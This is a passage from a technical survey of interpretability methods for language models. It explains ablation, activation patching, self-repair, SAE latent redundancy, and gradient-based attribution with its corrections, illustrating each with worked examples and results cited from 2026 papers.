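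Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take pairs of statements that differ only in being true or false. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, the replacement value $v$ corresponds to the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron past its value on the false one. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal already there. Averaging the effect of zeroing over both kinds of statement therefore combines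 two opposite interventions.

### When patching and ablation disagree

The indirect effect in the first section relies on *patching*, which replaces a value with the one from a matched input. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that a component can matter under patching without mattering under ablation, even in a model simple enough for every contribution to add up exactly.

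In this model, a score is a sum of contributions plus a constant, and its sign determines which of two answers the model gives. Let component $i$ contribute $c_i(A)$ on input A and $c_i(B)$ on input B. Patching the component from A into B changes the score on B by $c_i(A) - c_i(B)$, while ablating it changes the score by $-c_i(B)$. The effect of patching depends on how the contribution differs between the inputs, while the effect of ablation depends only on the contribution on B, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

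Suppose two components each contribute 1 on A and −0.5 on B, with no constant, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one on B gives −0.5, which leaves the answer the same. A researcher who only patched would conclude that each component decides the answer, and one who only ablated would conclude that neither does.

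Measuring loss reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. If the score is the log odds between the two answers, the original loss on B is 0.31 nats. One ablation raises the loss by 0.16 nats, and one patch raises it by 0.66 nats.

### Why single effects do not add up

If ablation effects simply added, one could measure each latent once and calculate the cost of removing any group. The later layers can combine latents in ways that make this impossible. Suppose that latents 1 and 2 both have the value 1 on the same tokens, and that a later layer computes

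$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1).$$

With both latents present, $r$ is 2 − 1 = 1. With either one removed, $r$ is still 1, because 1 − 0 = 1. It falls to 0 only when both are removed. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 when $r$ is 1 and 0.1 when $r$ is 0, removing either latent alone doesn't change the loss, but removing both raises it by ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08 nats, on every token where they occur.

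If the layer instead computes $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, it needs both latents, and the sum of the single effects is too large:

| Later layer needs | Remove 1 | Remove 2 | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either latent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.08 nats |
| Both latents | 2.08 nats | 2.08 nats | 4.16 nats | 2.08 nats |

In the first row, single ablations give the two latents the same score as a latent with no function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves more generally that measurements on single units in the intact network may be unable to distinguish an irrelevant unit from a backup that does nothing until another part of the network fails. It proposes removing a primary set of units first and then measuring how the effects of the others change. In the example, latent 2 has an effect of 0 in the intact model and 2.08 nats once latent 1 is removed.

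Removing a feature together with its backups requires first knowing which features those are. A dictionary of 16,384 latents, a common size, has about 134 million pairs, and a feature may have more than one backup.

The amount of redundancy measured also depends on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants. After removing such a latent, they checked how highly the same layer still ranked that word as a prediction, and counted the latent as recovered if the word's rank stayed within twice its original value. For one family of SAEs on Llama-based models, 96 to 98% of the latents recovered, compared with 62 to 71% for a different family on Gemma-2 models. Both the language models and the SAEs differ in that comparison, so it can't show what caused the gap. But on a single model, Gemma-3-1B, one kind of SAE gave 91% and another 68%.

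### Later layers that compensate

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often change in ways that offset some of the damage. This response, called *self-repair*, makes the ablation effect smaller than the removed part's original contribution, and it suggests that the model has backup parts that can take over.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, at least for the task they studied. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron receives the first one's output and subtracts 1 in response. Together they add 2. If we remove the first neuron, the second no longer subtracts 1, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The second neuron is following the same rule as before, although the smaller drop makes it look as though it is compensating for the missing neuron.

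They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each of which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons through a range of doses and, at each dose, measured how much other directions later in the network contributed to the verdict. If a later direction switched on as a backup, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. If it were a fixed response to the core, its contribution would follow a straight line:

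$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the response. Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the values at two further doses with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

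The linear rule holds only while the core neurons stay between their values on the true statement and the false one. The researchers also chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of opponents to supporters is weak evidence about the network as a whole. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the heads before them. These results don't rule out true backups elsewhere, but they show that a smaller-than-expected ablation effect is not by itself evidence of one.

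Three of the models in the experiment had two core neurons. At low doses, altering both neurons moved the later directions by more than the sum of the two separate changes, because when only one was altered, the other still carried part of the signal.

The smaller change in loss correctly measures how much worse the model gets when the feature is missing, but not how much the feature was contributing while it was there.

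### Comparison with random latents

Deleting almost anything from a layer disturbs the model a little, and larger deletions disturb it more. An ablation effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary deletion of the same size would do. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds a control set by adding randomly chosen latents until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the latents under study. Deleting either set then removes about the same amount of activation, so any difference in effect comes from which latents were removed.

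Cho and colleagues compared each single-word latent with a random control latent from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of its own. After correction for multiple tests, removing the single-word latent lowered its word's logit more than removing the control did in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. The result was weakest for one dictionary on Gemma-3-1B, where it held in only 9 of 26 layers.

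A latent can pass the test and still have only a small effect. Removing latents that respond to ordinary nouns lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of them changed it by more than 0.1. For latents that respond to numbers, the average drop was 0.522. In the Gemma models, removing latents in the last quarter of the layers generally lowered the word's logit several times as much as removing those in the first quarter, and in one case 30 times as much. Removals in early layers caused more disturbance in the layers that followed. Ranking latents by their effect on the word's logit would therefore favour late layers.

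### The latents with the largest effects

Delisle and Tan studied the latents with the largest ablation effects. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of each of ten language models, removed each latent in turn from the reconstruction, and ranked the latents by the rise in loss. In GPT-2, removing a single latent could raise the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 17%.

An SAE trained on the same GPT-2 activations from a different random start rarely finds such a latent again. It ought to if the latent were, as it appears, one of the most important things that GPT-2 represents. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as found again if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. By this measure, the other SAE found about 47% of all latents but only 5.5% of the top 50.

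They trace this to *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. Because of them, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. Their SAEs kept the 64 largest latents on each token and did not penalize latent size. Such an SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one latent along it, or with several latents that point mostly elsewhere and whose perpendicular components cancel. Both solutions reconstruct the activation equally well, and different training runs produce different sets of latents.

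If the activation has length 1 along the dominant direction and two latents point 80 degrees to either side of it, each latent needs a value of about 2.9 to reconstruct the activation. Their sideways parts cancel, and their parts along the direction add up to 1. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves a squared error of 8.3, because nothing cancels the other's sideways part. The loss may rise sharply, but the increase comes from how the dictionary split the activation.

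To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan split each top latent's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it, and removed the parts separately. The table covers nine of the ten models, all but Llama-3.1-70B. Its middle columns compare the summed effects of these partial removals with those of removing the whole latents:

| Model | Mean effect of top 50 (nats) | Removing only the part along the dominant direction | Removing only the part at right angles | Top 50 found again in another SAE |
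|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.097 | 1% | 98% | 5.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.037 | 2% | 105% | 47.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.069 | −1% | 100% | 13% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.054 | 21% | 88% | 6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.040 | 34% | 78% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.017 | 17% | 71% | 39.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.110 | 5% | 92% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.016 | −3% | 106% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | −6% | 107% | 92% |

The two percentages need not add to 100, because the loss is not linear. In most of the models, removing only the part at right angles to the dominant direction causes almost all the damage, even though it leaves the reconstruction of that direction intact. This alone does not prove that cancellation is the cause, because an ordinary feature unrelated to the dominant direction would show the same pattern. The top latents in the Gemma models are presumably ordinary features of this kind, since they recur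 in other SAEs. The evidence for cancellation is stronger in GPT-2 and Qwen, where removing the part at right angles has a large effect and the top latents do not recur.

Removing latents together supports the same interpretation. In GPT-2, the effects of removing the 50 latents one at a time add up to 4.8 nats, but removing a group of 455 latents partly aligned with the dominant direction raised the loss by only 2.4 nats. In Qwen, the top 50 individual effects add up to 5.5 nats, and removing those latents together raised the loss by 5.7 nats. These two figures are close only by coincidence, because the individual removals raised the loss almost entirely through changes at right angles to the dominant direction, while in the joint removal, losing the dominant direction alone accounted for 4.4 nats.

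Excluding the partly aligned latents from the ranking removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the dictionary and changes the results considerably. In GPT-2, the mean effect of the top 50 falls from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, and 77.5% of them now recur. GPT-2's top latents had seemed to matter more than five times as much as Gemma-2-9B's, but after the correction they matter slightly less (0.013 against 0.015 nats). Delisle and Tan also tested the rankings by altering five latents from each model's top 50 to try to switch its preference between "is" and "are". Altering latents from the original ranking never switched the preference in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, while altering those from the corrected ranking did so in 9%, 32% and 4% of trials, respectively.

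Replacing latents with a value other than zero does not reliably solve the problem. With the mean, only 4% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. Resampled values also gave 4% when they could switch on a latent that had been off. When they only replaced one positive value with another, 83% recurred in GPT-2 but just 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Penalizing the size of the latents during training worked much better, raising the figure for GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction quality.

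### Repeating an ablation with another dictionary

Removing a direction may have different effects in two dictionaries, even if both contain it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into lists of numbers. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different random starts and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then matched every sampled latent with one from each of the other four SAEs, choosing pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

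For each pair, Li removed one latent, recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output, and then separately removed its partner and recorded the change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over the test images. A partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

Of the pairs, 12% passed at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% at a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% at a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li matched latents with SAEs whose directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained latents. The effects of removal therefore carried over from one dictionary to another far more often than expected by chance, but most pairs failed in two of the three settings.

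The reason lies partly in when the latents are active. Let $c$ be the cosine between two latents' directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations across the tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The mismatch between what the two contribute at their own layer, measured in the same way as the mismatch at the output, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

With equal strengths, almost identical directions ($c = 0.95$) and moderately similar activations ($\rho = 0.7$), the mismatch is 0.67, far above the limit. The formula predicted the outcome at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Few of the failures can be explained by a latent from one SAE being split among several in another. When Li fitted a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution, the number of passes at the middle layer of DINOv2 rose only from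 304 to 345.

Li's experiments measure the change in a vision encoder's output rather than a language model's loss. The SAEs with the lowest pass rate were also the least sparse, with about 550 latents active at a time. The strictest requirement was that a removal carry over to all four other SAEs, and 50 of the 640 sampled latents met it at the middle layer of DINOv2 and 368 at its late layer.

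## Estimating removal effects from gradients

Measuring ablation effects takes one extra run of the model per latent on every text in the sample, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs 16,384 extra runs per text. It needs far more if each position in the text is measured separately. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, on a single 1,024-token prompt. Gradients approximate the effects of ablating all of them in one extra pass.

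### One backward pass for every latent

Training relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss and computes its gradient: the rate at which the loss would change with each number inside the network. Let $\nabla_x L$ be the gradient with respect to the activations $x$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives. For a change $\delta$ in the activations, Taylor's theorem gives

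$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \dots$$

Removing latent $j$ is the change $\delta = -z_j d_j$. If we keep only the first-order term, the estimate of the ablation effect $A_j$ is

$$\hat A_j = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_j\,(d_j\cdot\nabla_x L)\big].$$

Suppose a latent has the value 2 on some token, and the loss falls at a rate of 0.1 nats per unit along its direction. The estimated increase in loss from removing the latent is then 0.2 nats. To estimate the effect of patching in a value $z_j'$ from another input, one replaces $-z_j$ with $z_j' - z_j$. This method is called *attribution patching*.

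One forward pass gives every $z_j$, and one backward pass gives $\nabla_x L$. Estimating the effect of removing each latent then takes only a dot product. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so estimates for the whole dictionary take about as much as three forward passes. Patching needs a second forward pass, on the other input.

Software can also compute the gradient with respect to $z_j$ directly, but Marks and colleagues note that if it recalculates the error term whenever a latent changes, the change in the error cancels the change in the latent and every gradient is zero. They therefore hold the error term fixed here too.

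Estimating removal effects from gradients predates language models. Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, normally 1, and took the derivative with respect to that coefficient. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) used the product of activation and gradient to choose which parts of an image network to delete.

The first-order estimate for removing a group of latents is always the sum of the estimates for its members, but the actual effect of removing the group need not equal the sum of the individual effects. In the earlier example, where a later layer needed at least one of two latents, both gradients are zero, so the estimate for removing the pair is also zero, although removing it raises the loss by 2.08 nats. The terms in the sum can also have opposite signs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show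 that patching part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it, because patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the loss only near the current activations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example of how this can mislead. The function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

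rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the first-order estimate is that setting $x$ to zero does nothing. In fact it lowers the output by 1.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight path from the replacement value to the actual one. In the example, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect, 1. For a single latent, let $x_s = x - (1-s)z_j d_j$ be the activation with a fraction $s$ of the latent left in place. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

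$$L(x - z_j d_j) - L(x) = -\int_0^1 z_j\,d_j\cdot\nabla_x L(x_s)\,ds .$$

The right-hand side equals the full effect of removal, no matter how curved the loss is. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a few points, and Marks and colleagues use ten.

If the path changes many latents at once, the attributions add up to the effect of changing them all, which Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. But a latent's share is no longer the effect of removing it alone. In the example with two interchangeable latents, each receives half of the 2.08 nats by symmetry, although removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged.

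Changing one component at a time avoids this but takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for one task. Patching the heads directly would take only one forward pass each. A separate path for each component is therefore useful for studying the error of gradients, but it saves no compute over doing the intervention. Changing all the components together takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing each one alone.

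### Where the first-order estimate fails

Attention heads often produce the kind of flat region in the example above. A head compares a *query* vector at one position with *key* vectors at others, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, a small change in its score has almost no effect, but a large change can move the head's attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important keys and queries for this reason. They recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all the keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

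Kramár and colleagues also show that the estimate can fail when later layers oppose a component, as in the earlier examples of apparent self-repair, because the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect through those layers is −0.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a ninth, the estimated total is zero. To make such errors less likely, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Two of the worst misses this corrected were components whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects.

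Zhang and Wang trace most of the remaining error to curvature in the part of the network after the patched component. For neurons, correcting the estimate with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. In three families of models, this local curvature differed from the curvature of the whole network along the neuron by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

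Single latents are an easier case than attention heads, because removing or patching one usually changes the activations only a little. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for latents in most of a small model, but too low in its first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The correlations between estimated and measured effects were 0.9999 and 0.9996. A few latents with large effects can dominate a correlation, so the estimates may be less accurate for small effects.

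Gradients are much less reliable for predicting how one latent affects the latents of the next layer's dictionary. Many SAEs keep only the $k$ largest latents, so a small change can push one latent out of the selection and bring in another. An ordinary gradient doesn't capture this switch, because an unselected latent stays at zero until it is selected. Li (2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*) found that in five pairs of public SAEs, zeroing one latent changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases. Li's correction predicts every latent's new score and then selects the $k$ largest again. For one pair, it reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

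The more accurate predictions of the latents gave worse predictions of the model's output. When Li wrote the predicted values back into the model, the latents that entered and left produced a larger change in the activations than the model itself makes. The formula for $\hat A_j$ avoids this problem because its gradient runs through the language model, not through a second dictionary.

A common safeguard, which *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends, is to use the estimates to choose a shortlist of latents and then measure their effects exactly. This catches latents whose estimates are too high, but it misses important latents whose estimates are close to zero, since they never reach the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of components left off the shortlist, and use the results to bound the likely size of the missed effects.

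### Corrections published in 2026

The largest omitted term in the Taylor expansion is usually $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, and Zhang and Wang add it back. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, $H$ has almost 17 million entries, but the correction requires only the vector $H\delta$. To compute this *Hessian-vector product*, one takes the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and differentiates the result, which requires one more backward pass. In their timings, the corrected method took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

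When the change is large, the corrected estimate can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task below is the one with Mary and John, and the "facts" task asks the model to complete factual statements:

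| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The correction works very well in the first two rows and hardly at all in the last two. With integrated gradients, the error on the Pythia task was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, although it should approach zero as the steps become finer. Something other than step size seems to account for most of the remaining error.

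For the GPT-2 latents, a single correction reduced the already small errors by 82% at one layer and 86% at the other. The benefit is easier to see in a GPT-2 attention head that had the seventh largest effect on the names task. Attribution patching understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction, relative to the first estimate, to decide which components need it. In Pythia-410M, they flagged the 40% of components for which this ratio was above 0.3. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

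A single Hessian-vector product along the changes to many components gives each component its own curvature term plus its interactions with all the others. The correction for removing one component alone should include only its own curvature term. Isolating that term requires either a separate product for each component or many products in which the changes have random signs, so that the interactions cancel on average.

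In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a given prompt, attribution patching tends to be wrong in the same direction for many components. They therefore measure a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for all the unmeasured components. They use the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

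With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, compared with spending the same running time only on the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. The error on the names task almost doubled when Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task. It reduced the error in average effects on factual statements by 75 to 79% in two models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the calibration data were biased, because they had measured components mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. They have not yet tested either version on SAE latents.

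### Why attributions to the training loss cancel

In a fully trained network, the average attribution to the training loss can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. To see why, multiply the contribution of latent $j$ by a number $\alpha$ on every input, so that $\alpha = 1$ is the unaltered network. The average loss then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + (\alpha-1)z_j d_j)\big]\Big|_{\alpha=1} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_j\,d_j\cdot\nabla_x L\big] = -\hat A_j .$$

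If training could have made the same change by adjusting the weights, this rate must be zero at a minimum of the loss. Otherwise, making the feature slightly stronger or weaker would lower the loss, and training would not have reached a minimum. The average attribution is therefore also zero.

For example, let a latent be active in contexts where the next word is "are" 80% of the time and "were" otherwise, and let it alone set the odds between them. The loss is lowest when the latent contributes ln 4, or 1.386, to the log odds. Removing it makes the two words equally likely:

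| Change in loss on removal (nats) | "are" comes next | "were" comes next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | +0.277 | −1.109 | 0 |
| With the second-order term | +0.431 | −0.955 | 0.154 |
| Actual change | +0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |

The estimates for individual tokens have the right signs and plausible sizes, but they cancel out when averaged. Including the second-order term recovers most of the effect, and integrated gradients would recover all of it.

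The cancellation is exact when a trained linear map reads the quantity in question. Suppose that the activations affect the output only through $y = Ux$, that training is free to adjust every entry of $U$, and that $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. At a minimum, $\mathbb{E}[g_k x_i] = 0$ for every output $k$ and activation $i$. Since $\nabla_x L = U^{\top}g$, the estimate is

$$\hat A_j = -\,(U d_j)\cdot\mathbb{E}[z_j\,g].$$

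If $z_j$ is a linear function of $x$, then $\mathbb{E}[z_j g]$ is a combination of averages that are all zero, and $\hat A_j$ is also zero. The same reasoning applies to a network's own neurons and attention heads, even when many nonlinear layers follow. Each writes its output through trained weights, so multiplying the output by $\alpha$ is the same as multiplying those weights by $\alpha$.

SAE latents do not fit these conditions exactly. The encoder sets many values to zero, so $z_j$ is not a linear function of $x$, and the later layers of a language model are not a single linear readout. Training may still make nearly the same adjustment, and then the average will be small but not zero. The average can also differ from zero if training stopped early or if the test text differs from the training text.

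A penalty on large weights can also make a neuron's average attribution nonzero at the minimum. If training adds $c\|u_j\|^2$ to the loss for a neuron with outgoing weights $u_j$, its average attribution there is $2c\|u_j\|^2$. This value reflects the size of the weights and the strength of the penalty, not the neuron's usefulness.

Mozer and Smolensky estimated relevance using the absolute error instead of the usual squared error. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, so it vanishes as the outputs approach their targets, while the slope of the absolute error stays the same size however small the error is. They also found that the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so they smoothed it by giving each new value a weight of 0.2 and the running estimate a weight of 0.8.

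Kramár and colleagues prevent cancellation differently, by taking the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging. In the example with "are" and "were", this gives 0.444 nats, more than twice the actual effect of removal. The average measures how much the latent changes the loss in either direction, so a latent that hurts as often as it helps could score highly.

Choosing a different output measure can also avoid the cancellation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* estimates how much each latent contributes to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. Training minimises the loss rather than this difference, so the difference's average gradient need not be zero. In the example, removing the latent lowers the log odds of "are" by 1.386 whichever word comes next, and the gradient gives that number exactly.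 However, this measures how strongly the latent favours one answer, which may not match how much it helps to predict ordinary text.

The loss itself can also serve as the metric on a narrow task, because training drives the average gradient to zero over all the training text, not over every subset. Zhang and Wang found that, in one layer of Pythia-410M, attribution patching had only moderately larger errors for cross-entropy (41%) than for a raw logit (33%).

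*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows that attribution patching can perform badly on the training loss. McCann trained five small two-layer transformers to track nested brackets, and replaced the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer with its mean. The correlations between the estimated and measured changes in loss were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. With integrated gradients at 32 points, all five exceeded 0.9995. Across the six layers of Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients.

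McCann attributes the failure to convergence, since near a minimum the gradient is small and mostly noise, while the actual effect comes from the curvature. The stationarity argument leads to the same expectation, but it is not exact here because it covers removing a component's output but not replacing it with the mean. Covering the replacement would require trained biases, which the network lacks.

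The negative correlations are weak evidence that attribution ranks components backwards. With only ten components per network, correlations of about −0.2 could easily arise by chance. The results fit better with estimates that contain almost no information. The near-perfect score of integrated gradients is not independent evidence that the method works, since completeness guarantees it apart from errors due to rounding and step size, as McCann acknowledges.

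These results are compatible with the correlations above 0.999 for GPT-2 latents. Zhang and Wang patched single latents, which are small parts of an activation, on a narrow task where the same kind of answer was always right. McCann replaced whole components and measured the loss the network was trained to minimise.

### Firing frequency, activation size and correlation

The formula for $\hat A_j$ multiplies a latent's value by the sensitivity of the loss along the latent's direction. Ranking latents without gradients is even easier, and can be done by how often they are active, how large their values are, or how closely they follow the model's behaviour. However, the first two measures depend only on the latent's value and leave out the sensitivity. A latent can be large on every token and have no effect if later layers don't use its direction.

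*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first for the task barely changed this probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large as the first. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

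Correlation takes the output into account, but it cannot separate features that vary together. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are equal on every prompt, and one network copies the first to its output while another copies the second. The two networks give identical outputs on every prompt, so any score computed from activations and outputs alone is the same for both. But changing only the first coordinate changes the first network's output and has no effect on the second's.

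Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which the observed prompts never differ, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. More elaborate statistics computed from the same observations cannot resolve this. The gradient helps because it comes from the network's weights and describes how the output would respond to changes that no prompt has produced.

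The theorem assumes very little about how the network might respond away from the observed activations, and it applies most clearly to small samples. Each group in the experiments had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can differ in at most ten independent directions, so almost all of a typical edit lay outside those directions. Activations from a large body of text might vary in every direction, and this proof would then not apply. A correlation could still mislead, because it reflects differences between prompts, not the effect of changing one latent while the others stay fixed.

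Guo and colleagues removed single latents from four language models on tasks such as recalling facts and simple arithmetic. They compared the measured changes in the answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a *probe*, a linear regression of the output on the latent's direction. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35%.

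The probe's score is below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe reads only the last position in the prompt, and many latents are active only at earlier positions, so it predicts zero effect for them. The gradient's advantage was also smaller for the size of the change than for its sign, with an average error 11 to 30% below the probe's.

Sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by the probe, for every combination of model and task. This advantage depends on the size of the edit. When Guo and colleagues added a latent's direction at the largest strength it had reached on the prompts, the gradient still almost always predicted the sign of the effect correctly. At five times that strength, the measured response per unit differed from the gradient's prediction by more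 than half for most latents.

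## How sharply the loss curves along a feature's direction

When the first-order estimates for a feature cancel, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion can still be large. It depends on how sharply the loss curves along the feature's direction. It is also the term most like a toy model's loss, because both multiply a squared error by a number.

### The KL divergence of a small error

Suppose the activations $x$ contain a small error $\delta$. The later layers turn it into a change of about $J\delta$ in the logits, where the *Jacobian* $J$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every activation. If $P$ is the list of the model's original token probabilities, the KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions is

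$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top}FJ, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(P) - PP^{\top}.$$

$F$ is the *Fisher information matrix* of the softmax, which describes how fast the probabilities change as the logits change. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for any layer of a language model and uses it for *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. There is no first-order term because the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, where the error is zero. $G$ is also the exact matrix of second derivatives at that point, because the network's own curvature contributes only a term multiplied by the first derivative, which is zero (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026).

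The quantity $\delta^{\top}G\,\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes when tokens are drawn with the probabilities $P$. An error that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect, and one that only moves the logits of very unlikely tokens has almost none.

There is also a link to the gradients of the previous section. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss if token $t$ comes next. Then for any direction $w$,

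$$w^{\top}G\,w = \sum_t P(t)\,(w\cdot g_t)^2 .$$

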